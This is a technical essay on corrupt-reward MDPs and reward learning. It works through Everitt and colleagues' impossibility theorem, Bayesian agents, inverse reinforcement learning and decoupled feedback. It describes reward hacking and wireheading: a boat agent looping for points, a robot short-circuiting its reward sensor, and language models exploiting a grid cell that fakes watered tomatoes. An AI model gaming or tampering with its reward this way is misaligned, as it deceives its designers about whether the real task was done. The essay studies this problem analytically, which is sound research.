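The model covers errors with different causes. One occurred in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but scored on average 20 per cent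 more than human players.

In the CRMDP for this game, the observed reward comes from the score, and the true reward depends on what the designers wanted, such as a good finishing position. The corruption function raises the observed reward on the loop, where the shorter conference version of Everitt and colleagues' paper sets the true reward at 0. The scoring program worked exactly as written, so "corruption" here means only that the score didn't match what the designers intended.

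In another example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward of 1. So C_shower(x) = 1 for every true reward *x*, while C_s(x) = x in states where the sensor works. A reading of 1 in the shower gives the robot no information about the true reward for showering, because it would see 1 whatever that reward was.

The third example is wireheading, in which the agent hijacks its reward channel. The model represents this as moving into a set of states where the observed reward is far from the true one. A CRMDP has no special action for tampering and doesn't represent motives, so an agent that rewires its sensor and a robot that wanders into the shower end up in the same kind of state.

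The corruption function never changes, so the model fits Ring and Orseau's delusion box awkwardly, because the agent can reprogram the box at any time. If the box had finitely many settings, a designer could treat each combination of room and setting as a separate state. Everitt and colleagues leave open the general case, in which the agent can influence the corruption function. Everitt and colleagues' later analysis of reward tampering comes closer to that case.

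Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, implemented the distinction between true and observed reward in software. In each of their small grid environments, the agent sees a reward function, while a hidden performance function measures how well it does what the designers want. They trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, which optimised the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden function wherever the two differed.

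Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran text versions of the same grids with language models, without describing the task to them. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single reward tile. The loop resembles the lagoon, but it earned an average observed reward of 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.07 by completing laps. GPT-5-mini, unlike OpenAI's boat, had therefore not found a way to maximise a corrupt reward. A tomato-watering grid fits the CRMDP better. One of its cells makes every tomato look watered, much like the shower, and GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward against 3.41 on the hidden function.

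### Policies and worst-case regret

An agent in a CRMDP is a policy, a rule that chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on the observed history. That history contains the visited states, the actions taken and the observed rewards, but not the true rewards.

Everitt and colleagues represent the agent's uncertainty with a class of CRMDPs. The class contains every combination of a transition rule, a true reward function and a corruption function, each drawn from a set of possibilities. The agent knows the class but not which member it is in.

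They measure a policy by the true reward it loses. Let G(μ, π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect over *t* steps in environment μ. The regret of π in μ is

max over π′ of G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π)

which compares π with the best policy for someone who knows μ. The worst-case regret of π is its highest regret in any member of the class. A policy that does perfectly in nearly every environment still has a high worst-case regret if it does terribly in one.

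In the robot's house, heading from the hall to the cupboard with two steps remaining earns no true reward. Its regret is 1.056, the average true reward for heading to the kitchen instead.

### The mirror argument

Everitt and colleagues call their impossibility result a No Free Lunch theorem, after David Wolpert and William Macready's results of that name on optimisation. Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy, starting state and number of steps,

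worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that produces the same observations.

1. Take any environment μ, with true reward R and corruption function C. Its mirror μ⁻ has the same transition rule, the true reward R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s), and the corruption function C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). Even spacing makes 1 − R(s) a possible reward, and the class contains all functions, so it contains μ⁻.
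2. The observed reward in the mirror is C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in μ.
3. A policy chooses its actions from what it observes. It therefore behaves the same way in both environments and visits each state with the same probability.
4. At every step, the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. Over *t* steps, G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t.
5. Write G_max(μ) and G_min(μ) for the highest and lowest totals that any policy can expect in μ. By step 4, the best policy in the mirror is the worst one in μ, so G_max(μ⁻) = t − G_min(μ).
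6. The regret of π in μ is G_max(μ) − G(μ, π). In the mirror it is [t − G_min(μ)] − [t − G(μ, π)] = G(μ, π) − G_min(μ). The two regrets add up to G_max(μ) − G_min(μ), so at least one of them is half of this or more.
7. Choose the μ for which G_max(μ) − G_min(μ) is largest. No policy can lose more than this in any environment, and the worst policy for this μ does lose it. Half of it is the bound in the theorem.

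Two details of the published proof are slightly off, but neither affects the result. The definition of regret includes the reward in the starting state, but the proof omits it. Every policy starts in the same state, so that reward cancels. The proof also includes the claim that the two environments give the same probabilities to whole histories, which under the paper's definition include the true rewards. The probabilities match only for observed histories, which is enough for the proof.

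For the robot, suppose rewards come in steps of 0.2. The mirror of its house is a house where the owner cares least about the kitchen:

| Room | Observed reward in both houses | True reward in the original | True reward in the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cupboard | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirror house, the meter is right about the cupboard and wrong about the other two rooms. The robot's totals over two steps from the hall add up to 2 for every plan, and its regrets add up to 1.056:

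| Plan | Total in the original | Total in the mirror | Regret in the original | Regret in the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the kitchen | 1.056 | 0.944 | 0 | 1.056 |
| Head for the cupboard | 0 | 2 | 1.056 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between them | 0.528 | 1.472 | 0.528 | 0.528 |

Everitt and colleagues use the shower example to explain the theorem. If their robot stands in the shower because the reading there is high, it does badly when that reading is corrupt. If it bakes cakes instead, it does badly when the cake reading is corrupt and the shower reading is correct, and its observations don't favour either possibility.

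### The smallest case

Two states with observed rewards 0 and 1 illustrate the argument. The agent can go to either state at every step, and its policy spends a share *p* of its time in the second. In one environment the observed rewards are accurate, so the policy loses 1 on each step in the first state, and its regret per step is 1 − *p*. In the other, the true rewards are reversed, so its regret per step is *p*.

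The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. A policy can make *p* depend on the readings, but the readings are 0 and 1 in both environments, so *p* is the same in both. The highest possible regret is 1 per step, for a policy that always picks the wrong state. A policy that divides its time equally has a regret of 1/2 in both environments, so here the theorem's bound is the best any policy can achieve.

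### What the theorem proves

The theorem is about the worst environment in a class, so it doesn't show that an agent will fail in any particular environment. A robot that trusts its meter does perfectly in a house where the meter is accurate, and the theorem establishes only that the class contains another house where the robot does badly.

The result applies to every policy, whatever the agent's goal, so it covers both agents that maximise observed reward and value learners with no incentive to tamper. More computing power or time doesn't help, since the mirror produces the same observations at every step. The proof also works when the agent knows the transition rule exactly. A Bayesian agent can initially consider one environment more likely than its mirror, but no observation will change the odds between them.

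The proof needs the class to allow every true reward function and every corruption function only in step 1, to ensure that the mirror belongs to the class. The same bound therefore holds for any class that contains the mirror of each of its members, even a class with only two members. For example, it holds for an agent that has ruled out everything except "all my readings are accurate" and "all my readings are inverted".

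Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if any corruption function is possible, there is effectively no connection between observed and true reward. The theorem is useful mainly because it means that anyone who proposes a solution must state what that connection is. Leike and colleagues, for example, concede that scoring agents on a function they can't see may seem unfair, but argue that algorithms can find the right behaviour even when the initial reward function is wrong. By the mirror argument, such an algorithm must depend on some assumption or information beyond the rewards.

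### Is a random agent the best possible?

In their conclusions, Everitt and colleagues say the theorem shows that, without some assumption about corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". This is correct if it means that all policies do equally well on average when an environment and its mirror are equally likely. By step 4, any policy's totals in the two environments add up to *t*, so whatever it gains over a random agent in one, it loses in the other.

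However, the summary is wrong about worst-case regret, which is what the theorem concerns. Suppose the robot has ten buttons, one of which takes it to the kitchen and the other nine to the cupboard. (Everitt and colleagues use a similar layout elsewhere in the paper to show that some simple ways of adding randomness don't help.) A robot that presses buttons at random spends nine tenths of its time in the cupboard. If the kitchen is worth 1 and the cupboard 0, its regret is 0.9 per step. A robot that presses the kitchen button half the time has a worst-case regret of 0.5 per step, and it can do this without looking at its meter.

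The theorem compares every policy with the worst one. It doesn't identify the best policy, and its lower bound on worst-case regret can be far below what the best policy achieves. Suppose the agent can go to any of *n* states at every step. When all functions are allowed, the same readings are compatible with every possible true reward function, not just two. Any policy spends at most 1/n of its time in some state, and that state may be the only one with any true reward. The worst-case regret is therefore at least 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.9 for ten states. A deterministic policy that visits all the states in rotation achieves this regret.

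*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) repeats the overstatement, saying the theorem proves that "no strategy does better than guessing". That claim does hold in the paper's own game, a version of the two-state case. Exactly one of two buttons gives a point, and a scorekeeper reports the results. After four accurate rounds, the reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result, and both explanations predict the same reports from then on.

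### Restrictions that break the mirror

The mirror replaces each true reward *r* with 1 − *r* and leaves the reading unchanged, so every accurate reading becomes false unless it is exactly 1/2. A restriction can exclude the mirror by limiting how many readings can be false, or which ones can be.

The simplest restriction is a state that the designers know to be sound. If they guarantee the reading of 0 in the hall, the robot can rule out the mirror house, where the hall is worth 1. Escaping this proof requires excluding the exact mirror, but that alone doesn't make the problem solvable, because the class may still contain other pairs of houses that the robot can't tell apart. For example, suppose only the kitchen is worth 1 in one house and only the cupboard is worth 1 in another, with the hall worth 0 and all readings the same in both. However the robot divides its time, over a long run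 its regret in one of these houses will be close to 1/2 per step or higher.

One verified result settles Nik Khah's game. Suppose an independent record shows that a button really paid 0 in round 5, and the scorekeeper reported 0. The scorekeeper was accurate in that round, and by the rules a scorekeeper that starts inverting results continues to do so, so all the reports are accurate and the buttons have swapped. Under these rules, a check of one round gives information about every other round. But in an unrestricted CRMDP, the corruption functions in different states are unrelated, so a check in the hall gives no information about the cupboard.

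Nik Khah also tested whether language models draw this conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B recognised an inverting scorekeeper every time. When the scorekeeper was accurate and nothing had changed, it still answered in 38 per cent of cases that the reports were inverted. The models had to reply with a single letter and couldn't reason in writing first, so the test doesn't show what they could work out if allowed to do so. It does show that a system can have sufficient evidence and still use it incorrectly.

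Another restriction limits how many states can be corrupt, and all of Everitt and colleagues' positive results rely on it. If no reading is exactly 1/2, each state is corrupt in at least one of an environment and its mirror, so a class in which fewer than half of the states can be corrupt never contains both.

Other papers limit the number of false readings instead of the number of corrupt states. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an adversary can corrupt only a portion of the reward samples. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the learner receives one label per episode, an adversary flips some of the labels, and the learner knows an upper limit on the number of flips. Any limit below the number of episodes excludes the mirror of an honest run, which would flip every label, but the definition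 also allows a limit equal to the number of episodes, which excludes nothing. Both settings differ from the shower, where every reading is false however often the robot returns.

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true rewards of two states can't differ by more than the distance between the states, which the designer specifies. This smoothness condition doesn't rule out the mirrored reward 1 − R, which changes exactly as much between two states as R does. They also assume that at least one state is sound, and that every corrupt state breaks the smoothness rule by more than any sound state does.

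In one of Mancuso and colleagues' grids, two corner cells are worth 6 but show 11, while the cells next to them show 6 or 7. Neighbouring cells are a distance of 1 apart, so their rewards should differ by at most 1, but the corner readings differ from their neighbours' by 4 or 5. Mancuso and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an algorithm can identify all the corrupt states from the readings. The class then cannot contain a mirror, which would have the same readings but different corrupt states. However, the designer has to choose a distance that suits the true reward before knowing that reward.

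Some restrictions that seem relevant don't affect the mirror argument, including Everitt and Hutter's restriction to utility functions that don't depend on the sensor's condition. If R doesn't depend on it, neither does 1 − R, so the proof is unchanged.

### Why a small error is the wrong assumption

If the true reward of each state were within some small ε of the observed reward, corruption would do little harm. The total observed reward of any policy would be within ε per step of its total true reward, so an agent that maximised observed reward would lose at most 2ε per step. The mirror argument would work only for observed rewards close to 1/2. If two states both have observed reward 1/2 but true rewards 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, the agent can't tell which is better, but it can always keep its regret to ε per step by dividing its time equally between them.

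Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because all their examples violate it. In the boat's loop, the shower and the hijacked channel, the observed reward is high but the true reward is small or zero. An assumption that fits these cases has to allow errors as large as the whole reward scale, so they limit the number of corrupt states but not the size of the error in each.

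## Why Bayesian agents fail even when few states are corrupt

Limiting the number of corrupt states rules out some hypotheses completely. A Bayesian agent's prior can instead give every hypothesis about corruption some weight, with more for the plausible ones. AIXI relies on such a prior for ordinary predictions, where enough evidence will correct a poor initial weighting. But an agent may never receive any evidence for or against a hypothesis about true reward.

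### Odds that never move

Take two environments, μ and ν, that have the same transition rule and show the same observed reward in every state, but differ in true reward. If the agent follows policy π, the probability of an observed history *h* in μ is a product over all the steps *i*:

P(h | μ) = Π π(a_i | history so far) × T(s_i | s_{i−1}, a_i) × [R̂(s_i) = r_i]

Here T is the transition rule, R̂ is the observed reward function, and the square bracket equals 1 if the state really shows the reading r_i and 0 otherwise. The true reward doesn't appear anywhere in the product, so P(h | μ) = P(h | ν). If b is the agent's prior, Bayes' rule gives

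P(μ | h) ÷ P(ν | h) = [b(μ) ÷ b(ν)] × [P(h | μ) ÷ P(h | ν)] = b(μ) ÷ b(ν)

The odds after any history are the same as the odds before the agent did anything.

Suppose the household robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower. The robot considers two hypotheses. The first is that the reading is correct, and the second is that it is false and showering is worth 0. If the second takes 15 more bits to write down because its program has to describe an exception, a simplicity prior favours the first by 2^15, or 32,768 to 1. These odds stay the same after one shower or a million, whether the sensor works or the water shorts it. The robot values showering at about 0.99997, so it will leave the shower only for something it values more.

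A 15-bit prior disadvantage is easy to overcome when the hypotheses predict different observations. In the earlier example of two houses, the robot's moves succeed four times in five in one house and one time in five in the other. Each success multiplies the odds by four, so eight in a row would overturn odds of 32,768 to 1. A broader prior doesn't help in the shower example, because it adds hypotheses about true reward but no observations that could separate them.

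We can't conclude much about showers from the figure of 32,768 either. AIXI's programs only have to produce observations and observed rewards. To apply the universal prior to true reward, the designer must make each program also output the true reward, which the agent never sees. The length of that part of the program depends on how easily the chosen programming language expresses exceptions, and the agent can't test that part against experience.

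Statisticians call a quantity identified if different values of it would give the data different probabilities. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) cites Joseph Kadane's 1974 observation that identification depends on this relation between the quantity and the data, so it is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. A Bayesian can still give an answer when hypotheses fit the data equally well, but that answer comes from the prior.

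An agent can still learn something about corruption. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes how data can indirectly provide information about an unidentified quantity when its possible values depend on a quantity that the data identify. Suppose that before its first shower, the robot thinks the sensor there is accurate with probability 0.9 and stuck at 1 with probability 0.1, and that the true reward is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. An accurate sensor would show 1 only one time in eleven. When the robot sees a 1, its probability that the sensor is stuck rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and its estimate of the true reward is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725. It would rather be in a similar room where the sensor shows 0.8, because a stuck sensor couldn't have produced that reading.

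The robot learns all of this on the first visit, when the reading eliminates the hypotheses that predicted a different one, and learns nothing on the second. The result also depends heavily on the initial probability of 0.1. If the designer had chosen 0.001, the same reading would have raised the probability of a stuck sensor to only about 0.011.

### Learning from behaviour instead of rewards

An agent that learns by watching people faces the same problem. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts optimally or makes only random errors. People's mistakes are often systematic, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

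Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and *p* is a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning ability and biases. The observer sees only the policy π, and they assume it knows π perfectly to set aside other difficulties. A pair fits the evidence if p(R) = π.

Every reward function then fits every policy, because for any R there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. By the mirror argument, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

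Earlier work had found two milder ambiguities. First, multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so this ambiguity doesn't need to be resolved. Second, some reward functions recommend the same behaviour in one environment but not in all, and an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even observing the person in many environments may not help when the person's rationality is also unknown.

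The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as in the universal prior, and show that three useless pairs are always among the simplest. The table applies these pairs to a robot that has watched its owner.

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot maximising that reward function does |
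|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else | Acts exactly as the owner would, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else | Does anything except what the owner would do |
| Follows the owner's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Has no reason to prefer any action |

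The proof starts from the simplest pair of planner and reward function that produces π. A short program can compute π by applying that planner to that reward function, and another short program can build any of the three pairs in the table from π. Each of these pairs is therefore at most a fixed number of bits longer than the simplest pair, however complicated the owner is.

The other result is that the right pair (p, R) and its opposite (−p, −R) fit the owner's behaviour equally well, and their description lengths differ by only a few bits. Here −p is the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function before using it, so −p(R) = p(−R), and therefore −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A robot that adopts the opposite pair will conclude that its owner wants dirty dishes and consistently fails to get them.

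This is the double reversal of the mirror argument, with the planner in place of the corruption function.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which it can't derive from observation. They note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share such assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity.

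*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, explains why the same ambiguity is harmless in physics. Suppose invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment will change the odds between this theory and Einstein's, but that doesn't matter because both theories make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but a machine that maximises one will act very differently from a machine that maximises the other.

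### Replies to the argument about simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the bad pairs are "comparable" in complexity to the good one, meaning within a fixed number of bits. But if the two sign reversals add 20 bits, the prior favours the right pair over its opposite by about a million to one. They concede that the result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair is the single symbol "0", so they restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which the basic operations have short programs.

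Choosing the simplest pair leads to one of the three useless pairs only if the right pair is substantially longer than they are. The paper conjectures that it is and supports this with informal arguments. The right pair has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and individuals change their minds about it. Thousands of years of study haven't produced an explicit method for inferring preferences from behaviour.

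Critics have objected that these arguments show only that the right pair is complex. A person's policy is complex too, and the useless pairs must contain all of it. The shortest program that reproduces the policy might work by representing what the person wants and how the person reasons, in which case the right pair would be the simplest. Critics also object that the argument would equally undermine the use of Occam's razor to find the laws of nature, since a "law" that lists every event in history also fits all the data.

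The objection about the missing comparison is a good one, and the conjecture is still unproved, but the underlying weakness remains. If the right pair does win, it beats its opposite by a few symbols, and if the chosen language favours the opposite, nothing the person does will ever reveal this. I would not want a household robot's view of its owner to depend on that margin. The comparison with physics is less convincing, for the reason the angels illustrate.

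In practice, researchers supply the normative assumptions themselves. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with the methods economists use to estimate preferences from choices, and find that in both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Both assume that people maximise expected reward and that random shocks explain the rest of their behaviour. This can work well. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers are a favourable case, however, because most of them are trying to get somewhere efficiently.

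The assumption may be wrong for the person in question. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exactly how far a person's policy can depart from each standard model of behaviour before the inferred reward becomes faulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

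Schwarzer and colleagues train a system to predict rewards from behaviour without modelling the planner, using tasks where the reward is known. The system did almost as well as possible on an existing test with imperfect demonstrators. Knowing the rewards allows the odds to change, because different planners predict different behaviour for the same reward. But somebody has to know the true rewards in the training tasks, and people must behave the same way in training and in use.

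### Two agents and two generous assumptions

Everitt and colleagues ask whether a Bayesian agent can cope with a corrupted reward channel if corruption is limited and the environment is otherwise easy. They define two agents. Both have a prior b that gives every environment in the class some probability, and they differ in what they maximise:

- The RL agent chooses the policy with the highest Σ_μ b(μ) × Ĝ(μ, π), where Ĝ is the expected total observed reward.
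- The CR agent chooses the policy with the highest Σ_μ b(μ) × G(μ, π), where G is the expected total true reward.

The RL agent is an idealised version of ordinary reinforcement learners such as Q-learning, which converges to it in simple settings. The CR agent treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. If it has learned that a state with a high reading is probably corrupt and worth little, it avoids that state. The environment fixes the true reward of each state, so the CR agent gains nothing from producing a false reading, and it can fail only by not recognising corruption.

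Under the limited-corruption assumption, the designers have ensured that a set of safe states is uncorrupted, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory. At most *q* of the remaining states, which Everitt and colleagues call risky, are corrupt, but the agent doesn't know which. If there are no safe states and *q* is the total number of states, the assumption rules nothing out, and if *q* is 0 there is no corruption.

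The easy-environment assumption has three parts. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can't fall into a trap. It can stay in any state indefinitely. Finally, for every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth 1/2 or more. This last part excludes environments in which every state is worth nothing except one with a false reading of 0, which no agent could be expected to find.

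Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can stay in any state it chooses, partly because this makes a negative result stronger. They admit that agents outside toy problems usually can't do this.

### Swapping the best room and the worst

In an example house with four risky rooms, A to D, the robot can press a button to go directly to any of them. Rewards can be 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and at most two rooms are corrupt. With four rooms, the last part of the easy-environment assumption means the lowest true reward is at least 1/4, the second lowest at least 1/2, the third at least 3/4, and the highest is 1.

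| Room | Reading | True reward if every reading is sound | True reward if A and D are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

The assumptions allow both houses. The second has two corrupt rooms and the same four true rewards as the first, in a different order. The readings are identical in both houses, so the robot's odds between them never change, and it behaves the same way in each.

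The RL agent tries the rooms and settles in D. If every reading is accurate, it has chosen the best room. If A and D are swapped, it receives a true reward of 1/4 at every step in D, while an agent that knew the true rewards would receive 1. Its average regret per step therefore approaches 3/4 as the initial exploration becomes a negligible fraction of its total steps.

The CR agent may not settle in D. With a prior like the one about the stuck sensor, it might distrust a reading of 1 and prefer room C. But once it has seen all four readings it has nothing more to learn, and it stays in whichever room its prior rates highest. For each choice, the class contains a house in which that room is the worst:

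| Room the CR agent prefers | True rewards of A, B, C and D in the bad house | Corrupt rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | None |
| B | 1, 1/4, 3/4, 1 | A and B |
| C | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1 | A and C |
| D | 1, 1/2, 3/4, 1/4 | A and D |

In every row the preferred room is worth 1/4 and another room is worth 1, so the regret is again 3/4 per step. This argument is the whole proof of Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 16. With *n* risky states and rewards evenly spaced from 1/n to 1, the regret of both agents approaches 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.9 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred. No policy could do worse, since every reward in the class is between 1/n and 1.

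The theorem requires *q* to be at least 2. If at most one room in the example could be corrupt, a false reading in D would mean that A, B and C were worth 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. No room would then be worth 1, which would violate the easy-environment assumption, so D must be the best room. Adding safe rooms doesn't change the result, because in the proof they are all worth 1/4, which gives the robot no information about the other rooms.

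For the CR agent, the theorem also requires a prior under which at least one possible set of readings would lead the agent to expect one state to be strictly better than all the others. If several states always tied, the agent could divide its time between them and lose less. Exact ties are rare, and Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors meet the condition, though some very uniform ones may not. Even a tiny preference is enough, because the agent maximises. If it values one room at 0.700 and another at 0.701, it will spend practically all its time in the second.

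### What the theorem costs the CR agent

Everitt and colleagues correctly conclude that an agent which uses observed reward as evidence of true reward is not a fail-safe solution. But their theorem does not show that the CR agent is no better than the RL agent. By definition, no policy earns more true reward than the CR agent on average under the CR agent's own prior. The theorem instead measures each agent in the house that is worst for it, however little probability the prior gives that house.

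In the example, 33 true reward functions are consistent with the four readings and both assumptions, and in 27 of them D is worth 1. If the CR agent gives all 33 equal weight after seeing the readings, it values D at about 0.92 and the next best room, C, at about 0.74, so it settles in D. The table compares this with visiting the four rooms in turn.

| Policy | Average regret per step over the 33 cases | Regret per step in the worst case |
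|---|---|---|
| Stay in D | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Visit all four rooms in turn | 0.27 | 0.375 |

Rotating through every room limits the worst case because the easy-environment assumption guarantees an average true reward of at least 5/8. A designer who trusts the prior should prefer the CR agent, but one who has no idea how corruption arises might reasonably prefer the rotation.

The theorem therefore matters to the extent that the prior is wrong, and not every error in the prior reduces the agent's reward. Suppose that either all readings are correct or A and D are swapped. The CR agent chooses D if it gives the swap a probability below 1/2. If it gives the swap a probability of 0.1, it chooses D, which is still the better choice if factories swap the sensors in 40 per cent of houses. If they swap them in 60 per cent of houses, D is worth 0.55 on average and A is worth 0.7, so the agent loses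 0.15 per step compared with an agent that has the right prior.

Such an error is serious because it lasts. An agent with a bad prior about which doors are locked will soon discover its mistake, but the CR agent could stay in D indefinitely without seeing anything unexpected. The designer has to get the prior right beforehand, using information from outside the reward channel, such as test results from the sensor factory.

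*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay on agents that can't see their reward directly, shows that replacing the true reward at each step with the agent's own expectation of it can hide this loss. The replacement leaves the expected total reward of every policy unchanged and makes the problem look like ordinary reinforcement learning with a visible reward. But it changes the regret, because the ideal agent used for comparison now knows how the environment behaves, yet values each state as if it didn't know the true reward. In the four rooms, staying in D would have zero regret by this measure, even in the house where D is worth 1/4.

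The essay also observes that if an agent only has to be optimal on average under its prior, "nothing is guaranteed for specific environments". Its solution is to consider only rewards that the agent could estimate by some experiment. In its example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier, but it can weigh a ball and find out. The four rooms allow no such experiment, because each room can be measured only by its own sensor, which gives the same reading every time.

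## Decoupled feedback: checking a reward from more than one state

Each of the four rooms is what Everitt and colleagues call self-observing, because the robot learns about a room's reward only by being in it. In ordinary reinforcement learning every state is self-observing, so the agent can't use what it observes in other states to check a high reward from a corrupt state.

Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn the reward of a state other than the one it is in. The model gives each state *s* its own observed reward function R̂_s. At each step the environment picks a state s′ at random and shows the agent the pair (s′, R̂_s(s′)), where *s* is the agent's current state. If the agent can't learn about s′ from *s*, the reward entry is blank. Corruption is any difference between R̂_s(s′) and the true reward R(s′). An ordinary corrupt-reward MDP is the special case in which the reward entry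 is blank unless s′ is *s*.

Suppose the kitchen robot's owner puts a screen in every room, and each screen shows a rating for one room at a time. The screen in the cupboard is faulty.

| Where the robot is | Rating shown for the kitchen | Rating shown for the hall | Rating shown for the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cupboard | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner sees only the three diagonal entries of this table, 0.6, 0 and 1, which led the robot to the cupboard in the earlier examples. Decoupled feedback adds the other six entries, two of which contradict the reading for the cupboard taken at the cupboard.

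An observation graph has a dot for each state and an arrow from *s* to s′ whenever the agent can get a report of the reward of s′ while in *s*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each dot has one arrow, which loops back to itself, while the house with screens has all nine possible arrows. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) uses a similar graph, but its samples are all accurate, so extra arrows only help the agent learn faster. With a corrupted reward channel, extra arrows can also help the agent find out which reports are false.

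### Why agreement is not enough

Three screens in a house may show the same reward for the kitchen and all be wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that their impossibility theorem carries over to decoupled feedback, because an agent can't distinguish a house where every screen is correct from one where every screen is wrong in a consistent way.

The mirror argument needs almost no change. If the true rewards change from R to 1 − R and the screens stay the same, the agent sees the same reports in the original house and the mirror house, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The proof doesn't depend on what the screens report or how many there are, so a thousand screens that agree are as consistent with the mirror house as one screen is.

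So some limit on corruption is still necessary. Everitt and colleagues adapt the assumption they used for the Bayesian agents. The designers guarantee that every report the agent receives in a safe state is accurate, and at most *q* of the other states give any false reports. In the robot's house, the mirror would make the kitchen worth 0.4 and the other two rooms worth 1. All three screens would then give false ratings, so the assumption with *q* = 1 rules the mirror out.

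### Two rooms

The smallest example has two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues consider the case where both rooms report a reward of 0 for room 1 and 1 for room 2. Any other pair of true rewards would make both rooms' reports false, so the robot can be certain of the rewards. If each room reported only its own reward, the robot could rule out just one of the four possible pairs. The table adds two cases where the rooms disagree.

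| Report in room 1 (rooms 1, 2) | Report in room 2 (rooms 1, 2) | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| 0, blank | blank, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

In the second row, the robot doesn't know what room 1 is worth, but it knows that room 2 is worth 1, the maximum, so it can go there and lose nothing. In the third row, it again can't tell which of the two rooms is corrupt. Whichever room it prefers is worthless in one of the two cases, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/2 per step.

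These cases follow from the rule that a value can be a state's true reward only if at most *q* observers contradict it. If *q* + 1 observers agree on a value, at least one of them must be reporting correctly, so the value is right. With two rooms and *q* = 1, two agreeing reports are enough, but the designer can't count on getting them. With more than 2*q* observers, the designer can count on *q* + 1 agreeing reports, because at least that many observers report correctly.

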